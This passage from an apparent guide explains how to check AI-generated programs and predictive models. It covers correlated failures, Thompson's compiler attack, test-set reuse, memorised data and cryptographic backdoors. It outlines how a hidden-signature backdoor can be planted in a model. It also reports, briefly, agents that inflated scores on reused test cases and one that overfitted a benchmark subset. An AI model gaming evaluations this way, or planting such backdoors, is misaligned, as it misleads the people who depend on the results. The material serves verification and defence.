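Suppose the town has three versions of the benefit program, and one of them uses "less than" for the income limit. That version refuses the family of three whose income of 2,000 is exactly at the limit, while the other two approve it. The rule uses "at most", so the refusal is wrong, and it would be wrong even if two of the three versions agreed on it. If the rule's wording were ambiguous, the disagreement would have revealed that, and the town would have to decide what the rule should mean.

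As in ordinary testing, random inputs are unlikely to include an income exactly at the limit. But the tester no longer needs a correct answer for every case, so a computer can run all 30,006 combinations of household size and income through every version.

### What agreement leaves open

Now suppose that every version wrongly adds 400 for the first member too. The limit becomes 1,200 + 400n, which is 2,400 for a family of three instead of 2,000. All the versions approve a family of three with an income of 2,300, and their outputs match for every input. A caseworker could expose the error by working out a single example.

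This could easily happen if the official summarised the rule as "1,200 plus 400 per member" and gave every model the same summary. Supplying the text of the rule itself is safer. Two people can also write precise versions of the requirement separately and compare those first. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a project that did this in a formal language, so the researchers could check mathematically that the two specifications were consistent before anyone wrote code.

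Versions can also agree because they resolve an ambiguity the same way, as all three models' versions did in nine of Shashank's ten coding tasks. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness the more often separately written versions contain the same mistake.

### Why separate versions fail together

Engineers first studied this question for *N-version programming*, in which several separately written versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. Some systems use only two versions and stop when the versions disagree. According to Knight and Leveson, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their results differed by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. The town could similarly send an application to a caseworker whenever two versions disagree.

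If versions failed independently, the chance that two of them fail on the same input would be the product of their failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually too optimistic. Consider all the versions that authors might write for a requirement, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this as the difficulty of an input. Two versions chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

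P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which would be the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it makes joint failures more common. This happens even if the authors don't copy from each other, as long as some inputs, such as incomes exactly at a limit, lead more authors to make mistakes than other inputs do.

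Take three versions that each fail on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally difficult, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Now suppose that all three versions fail on the same 0.2% of inputs, and that each fails independently on about 0.8% of the rest. The majority is then wrong on 0.2% plus about 0.02%, or 0.22%, which is seven times as often. A more extreme possibility is that 2% of inputs are so hard that half of all versions fail on them, and no version fails on the others:

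| | Equal difficulty | Shared failures on 0.2% | Half of versions fail on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given version is wrong | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two given versions are both wrong | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.5% |
| The majority of three is wrong | 0.03% | 0.22% | 1% |
| All three are wrong | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 0.25% |

In the last column, voting is no better than using a single version, but comparing the versions before use still works fairly well. With yes-or-no answers, a comparison misses an error only if all three versions are wrong, so it would flag three quarters of the inputs on which a given version fails. With numerical answers it could flag more, since wrong versions may give different numbers.

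Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried several assumptions. In one example, a single version failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs on average. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it took 17. They also showed that if more than half of all versions fail on some inputs, adding versions can make the majority less reliable, because the correct versions become more likely to be outvoted on those inputs.

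Testing cannot confirm that versions fail independently when the target failure rate is as low as one in a billion, because observing even one failure at that rate takes about a billion tests on average. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

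### An experiment with 27 programmers

To test independence, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

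Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, when only about 127 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed on each of two tests.

Different backgrounds gave little protection against shared mistakes. Students at both universities made them, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding sometimes makes the result wrong. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such joint failures.

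Comparing two programs can expose a mistake even when both contain it. For example, some programs that tested whether three points lie on a straight line checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees. Because the rest of their code differed, one of these programs failed on 231 tests and another on only 37 of those same tests. Comparing the two would have revealed the mistake in the first program on the other 194. Someone who understood that mistake could then have looked for it in the second program.

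The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still be useful, though less reliable than independence predicts. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of making inaccurate statements.

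### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same anti-missile problem to AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and each wrote one program. After 200 acceptance tests, 48 programs remained, and 27 of these never failed in a million random tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the random tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

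One geometric mistake caused most of the shared failures. Two of the conditions involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

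Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three versions and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups, which they consider strong evidence that the approach is useful. However, one very poor version accounts for more than half of the single-version failures. The other 47 versions averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that version. Groups that failed any tests failed about 416 on average, which suggests that voting almost never corrected the circle mistake when two of the three versions shared it.

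Their results are more encouraging for comparison. If a tester compares one of the 21 faulty versions with three others chosen at random, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the three never failed, since 27 of the other 47 never did. In that case, every failure of the faulty version would show up as a disagreement. The circle mistake seems to affect roughly 420 inputs in a million, so 10,000 random inputs would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of these.

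### Which differences between versions help

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making program versions different. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then grouped the rest and combined each group's outputs by voting. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a group of three 90% and a group of five 91%.

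To separate the benefit of diversity from the quality of the programs, they calculated how much voting would have helped if failures were independent, and what share of that gain the groups achieved. For groups of three, the shares were:

| What varied | Same for all three | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

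Using different models helped most, and changing the language helped a little. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even though one style asked for unconventional solutions. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor way to get an independent version. The choice of models also matters, since the best pair achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three, while some pairs of weak models gained little or nothing.

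The versions were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where a tester most needs them to differ. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on the same faulty shortcut. This is less of a drawback when comparing outputs than when voting on them, because programs that fail on different inputs produce different outputs, which reveals that something is wrong.

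No combination of models beat the best single model. Of the GPT-OSS programs that passed the basic tests, 98% were correct, while the best pair of models reached 97%. A tester should therefore take the artifact from the strongest available model and use the other models' versions to look for errors in it, rather than let weaker models outvote the strongest one. The study did not include the largest frontier models, which may behave differently.

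Research on other tasks also suggests that models from different companies are less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but a Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

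Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement in a way that allows for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. For yes-or-no answers, a basic form of the measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions, 81% because both are right and 1% because both are wrong. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

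Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The studies used different tasks, and the way the code study measured overlap may explain part of the conflict. With ten tests, two programs that fail the same five tests get an overlap score of 3. A program that fails only one test can't score more than 1 against a program that fails five, even if the second program fails that test too. Strong models fail fewer tests, so their failures may look more distinctive than they are. Better models may therefore not make comparison more reliable.

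Both studies of multiple-choice answers give a further reason not to let another model settle disagreements. Kim and colleagues showed that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

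For the benefit program, the town could ask models from two or three companies for versions and have a programmer write another. This would take little time because the rule is short. Neither study of generated code included a human version, so it isn't clear how much a programmer's version would add. But a programmer can at least ask the town what an unclear phrase means.

### Comparing compiled programs

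The tester can also compare program files, rather than what the programs do, to check whether the machine code a computer runs matches the source code people have read. If a generator delivers a compiled program along with its source, the tester can compile the source again with the same compiler and settings and compare the two files. They should be identical if the delivered program was compiled from that source, as long as the compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

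This check fails if someone has tampered with the compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had done this to the C compiler of the Unix operating system. The attack works in three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Add a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes again.
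3. Compile this altered source, install the result as the official compiler, and restore the original source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so reading it can't reveal the attack, but every newly compiled copy of either program still contains the attack.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect the attack with a second compiler, an idea that Henry Spencer had briefly suggested in 1998. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled its own source code. The tester then proceeds as follows:

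1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with a different, trusted compiler. The result is a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare this second result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from the first step will almost certainly differ from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code. But both should behave as the source code specifies, so they should compile the same source into identical files. If the second result is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source. If it isn't, someone may have tampered with the compiler, or one of the method's assumptions may be false.

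The main assumption is that the trusted compiler contains nothing that would affect this test. It can be slow, lack many features or even contain a different attack. It must also interpret the source code the same way as the suspect compiler, and the compiler that the source describes must always give the same output for the same input. The tester must also trust the machines and the program that compares the files. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions, and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate attack.

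Wheeler argues that the results of Knight and Leveson don't undermine this method. Their programmers made honest mistakes across a million different inputs. Here the only input that matters is the compiler's own source, and two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying attack by accident. An attacker could still tamper with both, much as one false proof got past two Lean checkers. Repeating the test with more compilers makes this harder, because the attacker would have to compromise them all. A tester can also use a compiler that nobody outside the organisation has seen.

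A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code. Someone also has to read the source of the town's benefit program. If it uses "less than", even an uncompromised compiler will produce a program that refuses the family at 2,000.

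## Checking generated rules and predictive models

The benefit rule gives every household one correct answer, but many decisions have no such rule. Suppose the town wants to predict which households will fall behind on their rent in the next six months, so that caseworkers can offer help early. Two families with the same income, size and rent may have different outcomes, and then no program that sees only those facts can be right about both. Since nobody can write a specification that gives the correct answer for each household, the town has to collect past cases and count how often a model's predictions match what happened.

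The model could be a rule list, in which the first rule that fits a household gives the prediction, or a scoring formula that adds up points. It could also be a small neural network or a decision tree. Each fork in a tree tests one condition, such as whether income is above 1,600, and every path ends in a leaf that gives the prediction. Language models can write trees from general knowledge. *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) describes a method that uses no training data, and *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) presents one that uses a few examples. Data from the town is needed to show how well such a tree predicts there, even if its conditions look sensible.

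A model can also have high accuracy without being useful. If 5% of households fall behind, a model that predicts nobody will is 95% accurate but misses every household that does. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-evaluated Tabula-8B, a language model trained to make predictions from tables. It was 94.9% accurate at predicting strokes, the same as a baseline that always gives the most common answer. It did no better than this baseline on 65 of 165 datasets. The tester should therefore compare every score with the baseline, and count missed cases and false alarms separately.

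### How many cases a test needs

Let p be the model's true accuracy in the population and p̂ its accuracy on n fresh cases drawn at random. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 2 points at 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n is ln(40)/0.0008, or about 4,600 cases. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. The bound holds for any model, however it was built, as long as the model was fixed before the tester drew the cases. The bound is also conservative, since for a model that is about 90% accurate, the usual normal approximation gives fewer than 900 cases for the same margin.

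Now suppose the generator submits 100 candidates and the town wants the best. The chance that at least one score is off by more than 2 points can be up to 100 times the chance for a single candidate. The tester therefore replaces 2/δ with 200/δ, which gives ln(4,000)/0.0008, or about 10,400 cases. All 100 scores are then within 2 points of the truth with 95% confidence. If they are, the candidate with the highest score is at most 4 points worse than the truly best one, because its score may be 2 points too high and the best one's 2 points too low.

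### Why reusing the test cases breaks the guarantee

The calculation for 100 candidates requires all of them to be fixed in advance. If the generator instead revises a model after receiving its score, the revised model depends on the test cases. The bound would then have to cover every model the generator might have submitted after any possible series of scores, which can be far more than 100.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much damage this can do. They generated 10,000 training cases and as many test cases, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a label set by a coin toss. No model can be more than 50% accurate on such data. The simulated analyst kept the columns that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them in a vote. With 500 columns, the vote scored over 63%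 on the test cases. If the model had been fixed in advance, its score on 10,000 test cases would have been within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy.

The selection explains the size of the error. A column passed only if its correlation with the label exceeded one standard deviation, 0.01, in the same direction in both sets. About 16% of random columns do so in a given direction in one set, so roughly 10,000 × 2 × 0.16² ≈ 500 pass by luck. On the test cases, each of these columns favours the right label by about 0.015 on average. Together they shift the vote towards the right label by 7.6, against a random spread of √500, or about 22, which makes the vote right 63% of the time. The shift disappears on fresh cases.

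The safest remedy is to draw new cases for every submission. If there aren't enough, the tester can reveal less about the results. Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure that confirms when training and test results agree, and returns the test result, with random noise added, only when they differ too much. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) proposes telling the model builder only whether each submission beats the best so far. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement. The tester can treat the models they produce as candidates fixed in advance. Under this method, a 2-point margin for all seven improved models requires about 27,600 cases.

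Reusing test cases often does less harm than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Claude build models for eight datasets. When the agents saw only scores, their results on the reused cases stayed close to their results on sealed cases. But when the agents could read the reused cases and were told to maximise the score at all costs, the score was inflated by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

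Those datasets had at least 5,000 reused cases each. With very few cases, scores alone can mislead. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent tried 34 methods of predicting an AI model's benchmark score from a subset of tasks, and checked them on six models. The error on these six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The town should keep a set of cases hidden until it has a final candidate, and use that set only once.

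### Flaws in the test data

Public datasets are a poor choice for the sealed set because the generator may have memorized them. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Elephants Never Forget* by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 some rows of a table and asking for the next ones. They also hid a distinctive value, such as a name, and asked the models to fill it in. Nobody can guess a series of random measurements, so a model that reproduces them must have had them in its training data. GPT-4 could reproduce all of two well-known tables, Iris and Wine.

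Memorisation inflated the models' measured accuracy. Small changes to the tables that left the prediction task the same lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on memorised tables but did not affect it on new ones. On the Titanic passenger list, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting who survived fell from 96% to 82%.

A model that can't recite a table may still contain information about it. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with multiple-choice questions about eight public tables. They found evidence of earlier exposure for four of the tables, including some that the recitation tests had missed. But they count a model as exposed if it beats random guessing, a lenient standard that a model could meet through general knowledge of which values tend to go together.

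In these experiments, the language models made the predictions themselves. A generated tree has the same problem if the generator had memorized the test rows when it chose the tree's questions. Testing the tree on rent records that were created after the generator's training, or were never published, avoids this problem.

Private records can still contain *leaked labels*, which are columns that reveal the answer. If the town's file lists the number of payment reminders each household received, a model can "predict" arrears almost perfectly, because the town sends reminders only to households that are already behind. A sealed test set won't expose this because it has the same column. The tester should check whether each input's value was known on the day the prediction would have been made. Leaks can be subtle. Eleven of Tabula-8B's 20 best results were on stock prices, and Gorla and Puduppully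 suspect that related columns made these tasks artificially easy. They also found test rows in the model's training data.

A test result applies only to the population it came from. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for pensioners and 70% accurate for working families. If 80% of the tested households are pensioners, its overall accuracy is 90%. If only 40% of the households it is later used on are pensioners, its accuracy falls to 80%. Testing on the most recent period, rather than on a random mix of years, gives some warning of such shifts.

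The same example shows how an average can hide a weak subgroup. Checking subgroups often takes more data than people expect. In a sample of 4,600, a group that makes up 5% of households has 230 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. For a 2-point margin in each of ten groups at once, the tester needs about 7,500 cases from every group, and so has to sample small groups more heavily. The paired-attribute test needs no outcome data and can detect unequal treatment with far fewer cases, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

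### Labels that a language model supplied

A *concept bottleneck model* first checks a case for named concepts that people can understand, then makes its prediction from those concepts alone. For the town, it might process caseworkers' notes, mark "recent job loss" or "new baby", and predict arrears from these marks. People used to choose and label the concepts, which is slow, so developers now often use a language model to do it.

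The labels can be poor. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT's labels for the features of bird species matched human labels only 21.8% of the time. A bird classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels was still 68.5% accurate, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels, so accuracy on the final task is a weak check on the concepts. A model can predict fairly well from a column called "recent job loss" that measures something else, and a caseworker who relies on that column to explain a prediction will be misled.

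To check the labels directly, the town can follow these steps:

1. Write a definition of each concept, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Have at least two people label a random sample of notes separately, without seeing the model's labels.
3. Measure how well the people agree. If they don't, the definition is too vague to check anyone against.
4. Compare the model's labels with the human ones, counting missed concepts and false ones separately, and repeat this for each important group of households.

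Raw agreement is misleading when a concept is rare. If 10% of notes mention a job loss, a labeller that never marks one agrees with a perfect labeller 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, using the same formula as the basic measure of similarity between models. In this example, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero.

In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several labellers, was 0.75 for both, which is usually considered substantial. A language model then matched the human majority on 98% of the texts for ambition and 93% for envy. But the researchers had first removed texts without a clear human label, so these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy on ordinary text. The town should keep borderline notes in its sample, because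 the finished model will have to classify them too.

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure the uncertainty of each machine-made label and account for it in training. If the finished model needs a language model to label every new case, that language model becomes part of the trusted base.

### Laws turned into code

When a language model translates a law into code, the law's text specifies the right answers, but people may interpret it differently. Testers usually compare the code's answers with those of someone who has read the same law. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) tested how much this comparison overstates the code's accuracy, using Korea's rules on which companies count as small or medium enterprises. Listed companies state their status in their annual reports, and these reports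 provided 10,901 records from 1,677 companies. Bae also wrote a program based on his own reading of the law.

| Rules compared | Agreement with Bae's reading | Agreement with company records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the relevant provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given no legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Bae's own program | – | 89.1% |

Judged by the first column alone, the generated rules look nearly perfect, and the legal text seems about twice as useful as it does in the second column. Bae's own program agreed with only 76.8% of the records for companies within 20% of a revenue ceiling, where small differences in interpretation matter most.

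The records aren't a perfect oracle either. Companies judge their own status and sometimes get it wrong, and Bae's program leaves out the tests of whether a company is independent of a larger group. In a sample of 60 disagreements, he attributed about a third to that omission. An audit had also found that about 2% of the labels taken from the reports were wrong. Correcting them hardly changed the overall agreement, but it did change the evidence on one disputed clause, where Bae's reading and a rival one give different answers for 189 records. Those records were almost evenly split before the correction, and afterwards 130 supported Bae's reading. When a few cases decide a question, someone should check each of them by hand, as Bae did.

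Tax law allows a stricter test. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models write a separate function for each computed cell of American tax forms. The models could correct their functions using one set of sample returns, and the researchers then tested the finished programs on 51 others written by accountants. GPT-6's program got all 51 right. Even if these were a random sample of real returns, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The returns also exercised only 73% of the program's branches.

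Han and colleagues also used Claude to look for proofs that, for 50 randomly chosen cells, the function written by Claude Opus 5.5 always gave the same result as a reference version. Claude proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences came from errors in the generated code. The seventh came from an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. Another model, GPT-5.5, made a mistake in the line that calculates refunds, which made its results wrong for every return with a refund but didn't affect other returns.

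By contrast, *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) used the same automated pipeline to generate rules about who may access a computer system and the tests for those rules. The rules passed 82.2% of the tests where access should be granted and 98.9% of those where it should be refused. These scores are weak evidence, as are any scores from a generator's tests of its own work. Georgetown University's experiments with food and health benefits, published in 2025, are closer to the town's situation. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that language models did better when the policy logic was simple and the prompts were detailed, and that people still had to review the output.

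### Checking every path through a readable model

A tester can examine every path through a small tree or rule list, which is more thorough than testing any sample of cases. A tree that applies at most five yes-or-no tests to each household has at most 2⁵ = 32 leaves. There are then at most 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of leaves, few enough for a computer to check immediately.

Suppose the town insists that a higher income must never help an applicant. Nobody knows in advance which households will fall behind, but this requirement is still precise. Here is a tree with two questions per household, which decides who gets an offer of help:

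| Leaf | Monthly income | Monthly rent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1,600 | up to 700 | no offer |
| B | up to 1,600 | above 700 | offer |
| C | above 1,600 | up to 600 | no offer |
| D | above 1,600 | above 600 | offer |

A pair of leaves breaks the requirement if three things are true:

- one leaf refuses and the other offers help
- some household could reach either leaf by changing only its income
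- the lowest income in the refusing leaf is below the highest income in the offering leaf

Of the six pairs, only A and D meet all three conditions. A household with a rent of 650 and an income of 1,600 gets no offer, but the same household with an income of 1,601 gets one. A random test would find this only if it happened to compare households with rents between 600 and 700 at different incomes. If no pair breaks the requirement, it holds for every possible household, including kinds the town has never seen.

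The same approach works for other properties, such as never using age. A tree of this size has at most 31 questions, so a person can also read them all. In a scoring formula that simply adds points, it is enough to check that income never adds any. The checks become much harder when a model combines many trees. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there could be up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, which is too many to check one by one, although a solver may still be able to prove some properties.

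Readable rules also make it possible to compare versions exhaustively. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares nine language-model translations of ten EU legal provisions, using a solver to list the cases on which two translations disagree. Translations with a similar structure didn't necessarily give similar decisions. Some disagreements matched real disputes among legal scholars, so a lawyer would have to settle them.

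The town still has to measure accuracy on fresh cases, since a tree that offers help to nobody also meets the requirement about income.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A trained neural network may have thousands or billions of numbers in place of readable questions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this makes it possible to hide a backdoor from any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change an application very slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

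One of their constructions works for any model and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only someone with a secret key can produce. In outline, the company adds a part to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in the last digits of the numbers in the application. If there is one, the added part sets the decision. Otherwise, the original model decides. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find a single application that the two versions treat differently. The altered model is therefore as accurate as the original on fresh test cases.

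In principle, someone who studies the network's internal numbers might be able to see the extra part. A second construction prevents this for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company uses the correct training method and the customer's own data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Even with the complete network and all the training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from one whose first layer is truly random.

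Both results depend on unproven assumptions of a kind that most cryptographers accept. The first requires signatures that nobody can forge, and the second requires certain mathematical problems to be too hard for any efficient algorithm. The second result also covers only particular kinds of network. The results rule out a general test that could certify any network from an untrusted source as clean. They don't show that generated models contain backdoors, which someone would have to plant deliberately.

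Protection therefore has to work without detection. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three options:

| Measure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Verify that training followed the agreed method | The customer must also control or verify the random numbers |
| Train the finished model a little further | The signature backdoor can survive this |
| Add random noise to each input before the model sees it | Works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, and can reduce accuracy |

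Later work, such as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), also looks at removing backdoors without first detecting them. A town with a small prediction problem has easier options. It can require a decision tree with 32 leaves, in which every decision is visible. If it needs a network, it can have the generator write the training code. The town can then check that code like any other program and run it on its own data with its own random numbers. It shouldn't use training data from the generator, because that data could carry a trigger or, through subliminal learning, an unwanted trait.

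### Proving that a model is close to the best

A test on fresh cases can show that a tree is 80% accurate, but not whether another tree of the same size would reach 90%. The town could find out by searching for the best tree itself, but that may take much more data than testing one tree. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff asked whether an untrusted party that has done the search can prove that its result is close to the best. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes their framework, PAC verification.

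The untrusted party (the prover) and the customer (the verifier) exchange messages, and the verifier also draws some labelled cases of its own. If the prover is honest, the verifier should end up with a model whose error is at most ε above the lowest in an agreed class, such as all decision trees of depth five. Even if the prover cheats, the verifier should almost never accept a worse model. The aim is for the verifier to need fewer labelled cases than it would to learn the model alone (*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, 2026).

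A simple class shows how such a proof can work. Suppose every model in it predicts arrears for households with incomes up to some cut-off. The prover submits one that is wrong in 11% of cases and claims that no cut-off does much better. As evidence, it points to two groups:

- 10% of all households have incomes of at least 2,000 and fell behind
- 10% of all households have incomes of at most 1,500 and did not

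Any cut-off below 2,000 is wrong about the whole first group, and any other cut-off is wrong about the whole second group, so every cut-off is wrong in at least 10% of cases. The submitted cut-off's error rate is therefore within one percentage point of the best possible. The verifier can check this without trying other cut-offs, by estimating the model's error rate and the share of cases in each group. About 6,000 fresh cases are enough to estimate all three to within 2 percentage points. If the prover has lied about the size of either group by more than that, the verifier will probably detect it.

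Finding a single cut-off takes little data anyway, so the verifier gains nothing here. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues found a richer class of models, with many separate cut-offs, for which verification takes far fewer labelled cases than learning. They also found a class for which verification takes nearly as many as learning, so whether the town could save data depends on the kind of model.

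A valid proof does not guarantee that a model is accurate enough to use, since even the best model in a class may be too inaccurate. A network with a backdoor could also pass, because the proof concerns average error, and a backdoor that affects only specially altered applications hardly changes the average.

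## Combining the checks and deciding whether to accept

The town could keep checking its benefit program for months. When it can reasonably stop depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely the program is to still have a serious flaw.

### Steps and stakes

A procedure that suits most artifacts has seven steps:

1. Classify the stakes: who would suffer from a mistake, how badly and for how long, and whether anyone could undo the damage.
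2. Write down the requirement, and settle unclear points with whoever is responsible for the rule, before generating anything.
3. Have someone other than the generator write the specification, the tests and the expected answers, without looking at the generated code.
4. Run the cheap checks first.
5. After each check, write down what it leaves open.
6. Accept the artifact, reject it, or accept it with limits, for example that a caseworker must confirm every refusal. A confirmed serious flaw means rejection, however many other checks the artifact passed.
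7. After every change, repeat the checks that the change affects.

For the first step, Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk. The answers place an automated decision system at one of four levels, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The level depends partly on how the decisions affect people's rights, health and finances, how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. Under the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level I system needs no peer review and may make decisions without human involvement, while a Level IV system needs expert review, a final decision by a person and Treasury Board approval. A wrong refusal can cost a family its rent money, so the town should treat its program as high-impact even though the code is short.

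Quick checks come first because a program that fails one doesn't need the slower ones. Suppose two checks take times t₁ and t₂ and reject shares r₁ and r₂ of all programs. The average time per program is t₁ + (1 − r₁)t₂ if the first check runs first, and t₂ + (1 − r₂)t₁ if the second does. The first order is faster when t₁/r₁ < t₂/r₂, so the check that takes less time per rejection should go first. A scan that takes one minute and rejects 10% of programs takes 10 minutes per rejection, while a review that takes an hour and rejects 30% takes 200. Hidden tests are an exception because the generator can learn from each result. Even if they run in seconds, the tester should save them for programs that have passed everything else.

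### Three artifacts, three combinations

A parser is a program that reads incoming data in a set format, such as the files that applicants upload. It needs different checks from the benefit rule or a script that someone will run once and delete:

| | Throwaway script | Benefit rule | Parser exposed to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Damaged files, leaked data | Wrong refusals | An attacker takes control |
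| Cheap checks | Approved packages, a quick read | Approved packages, boundary cases, paired ages | Approved packages, a security scan, malformed files |
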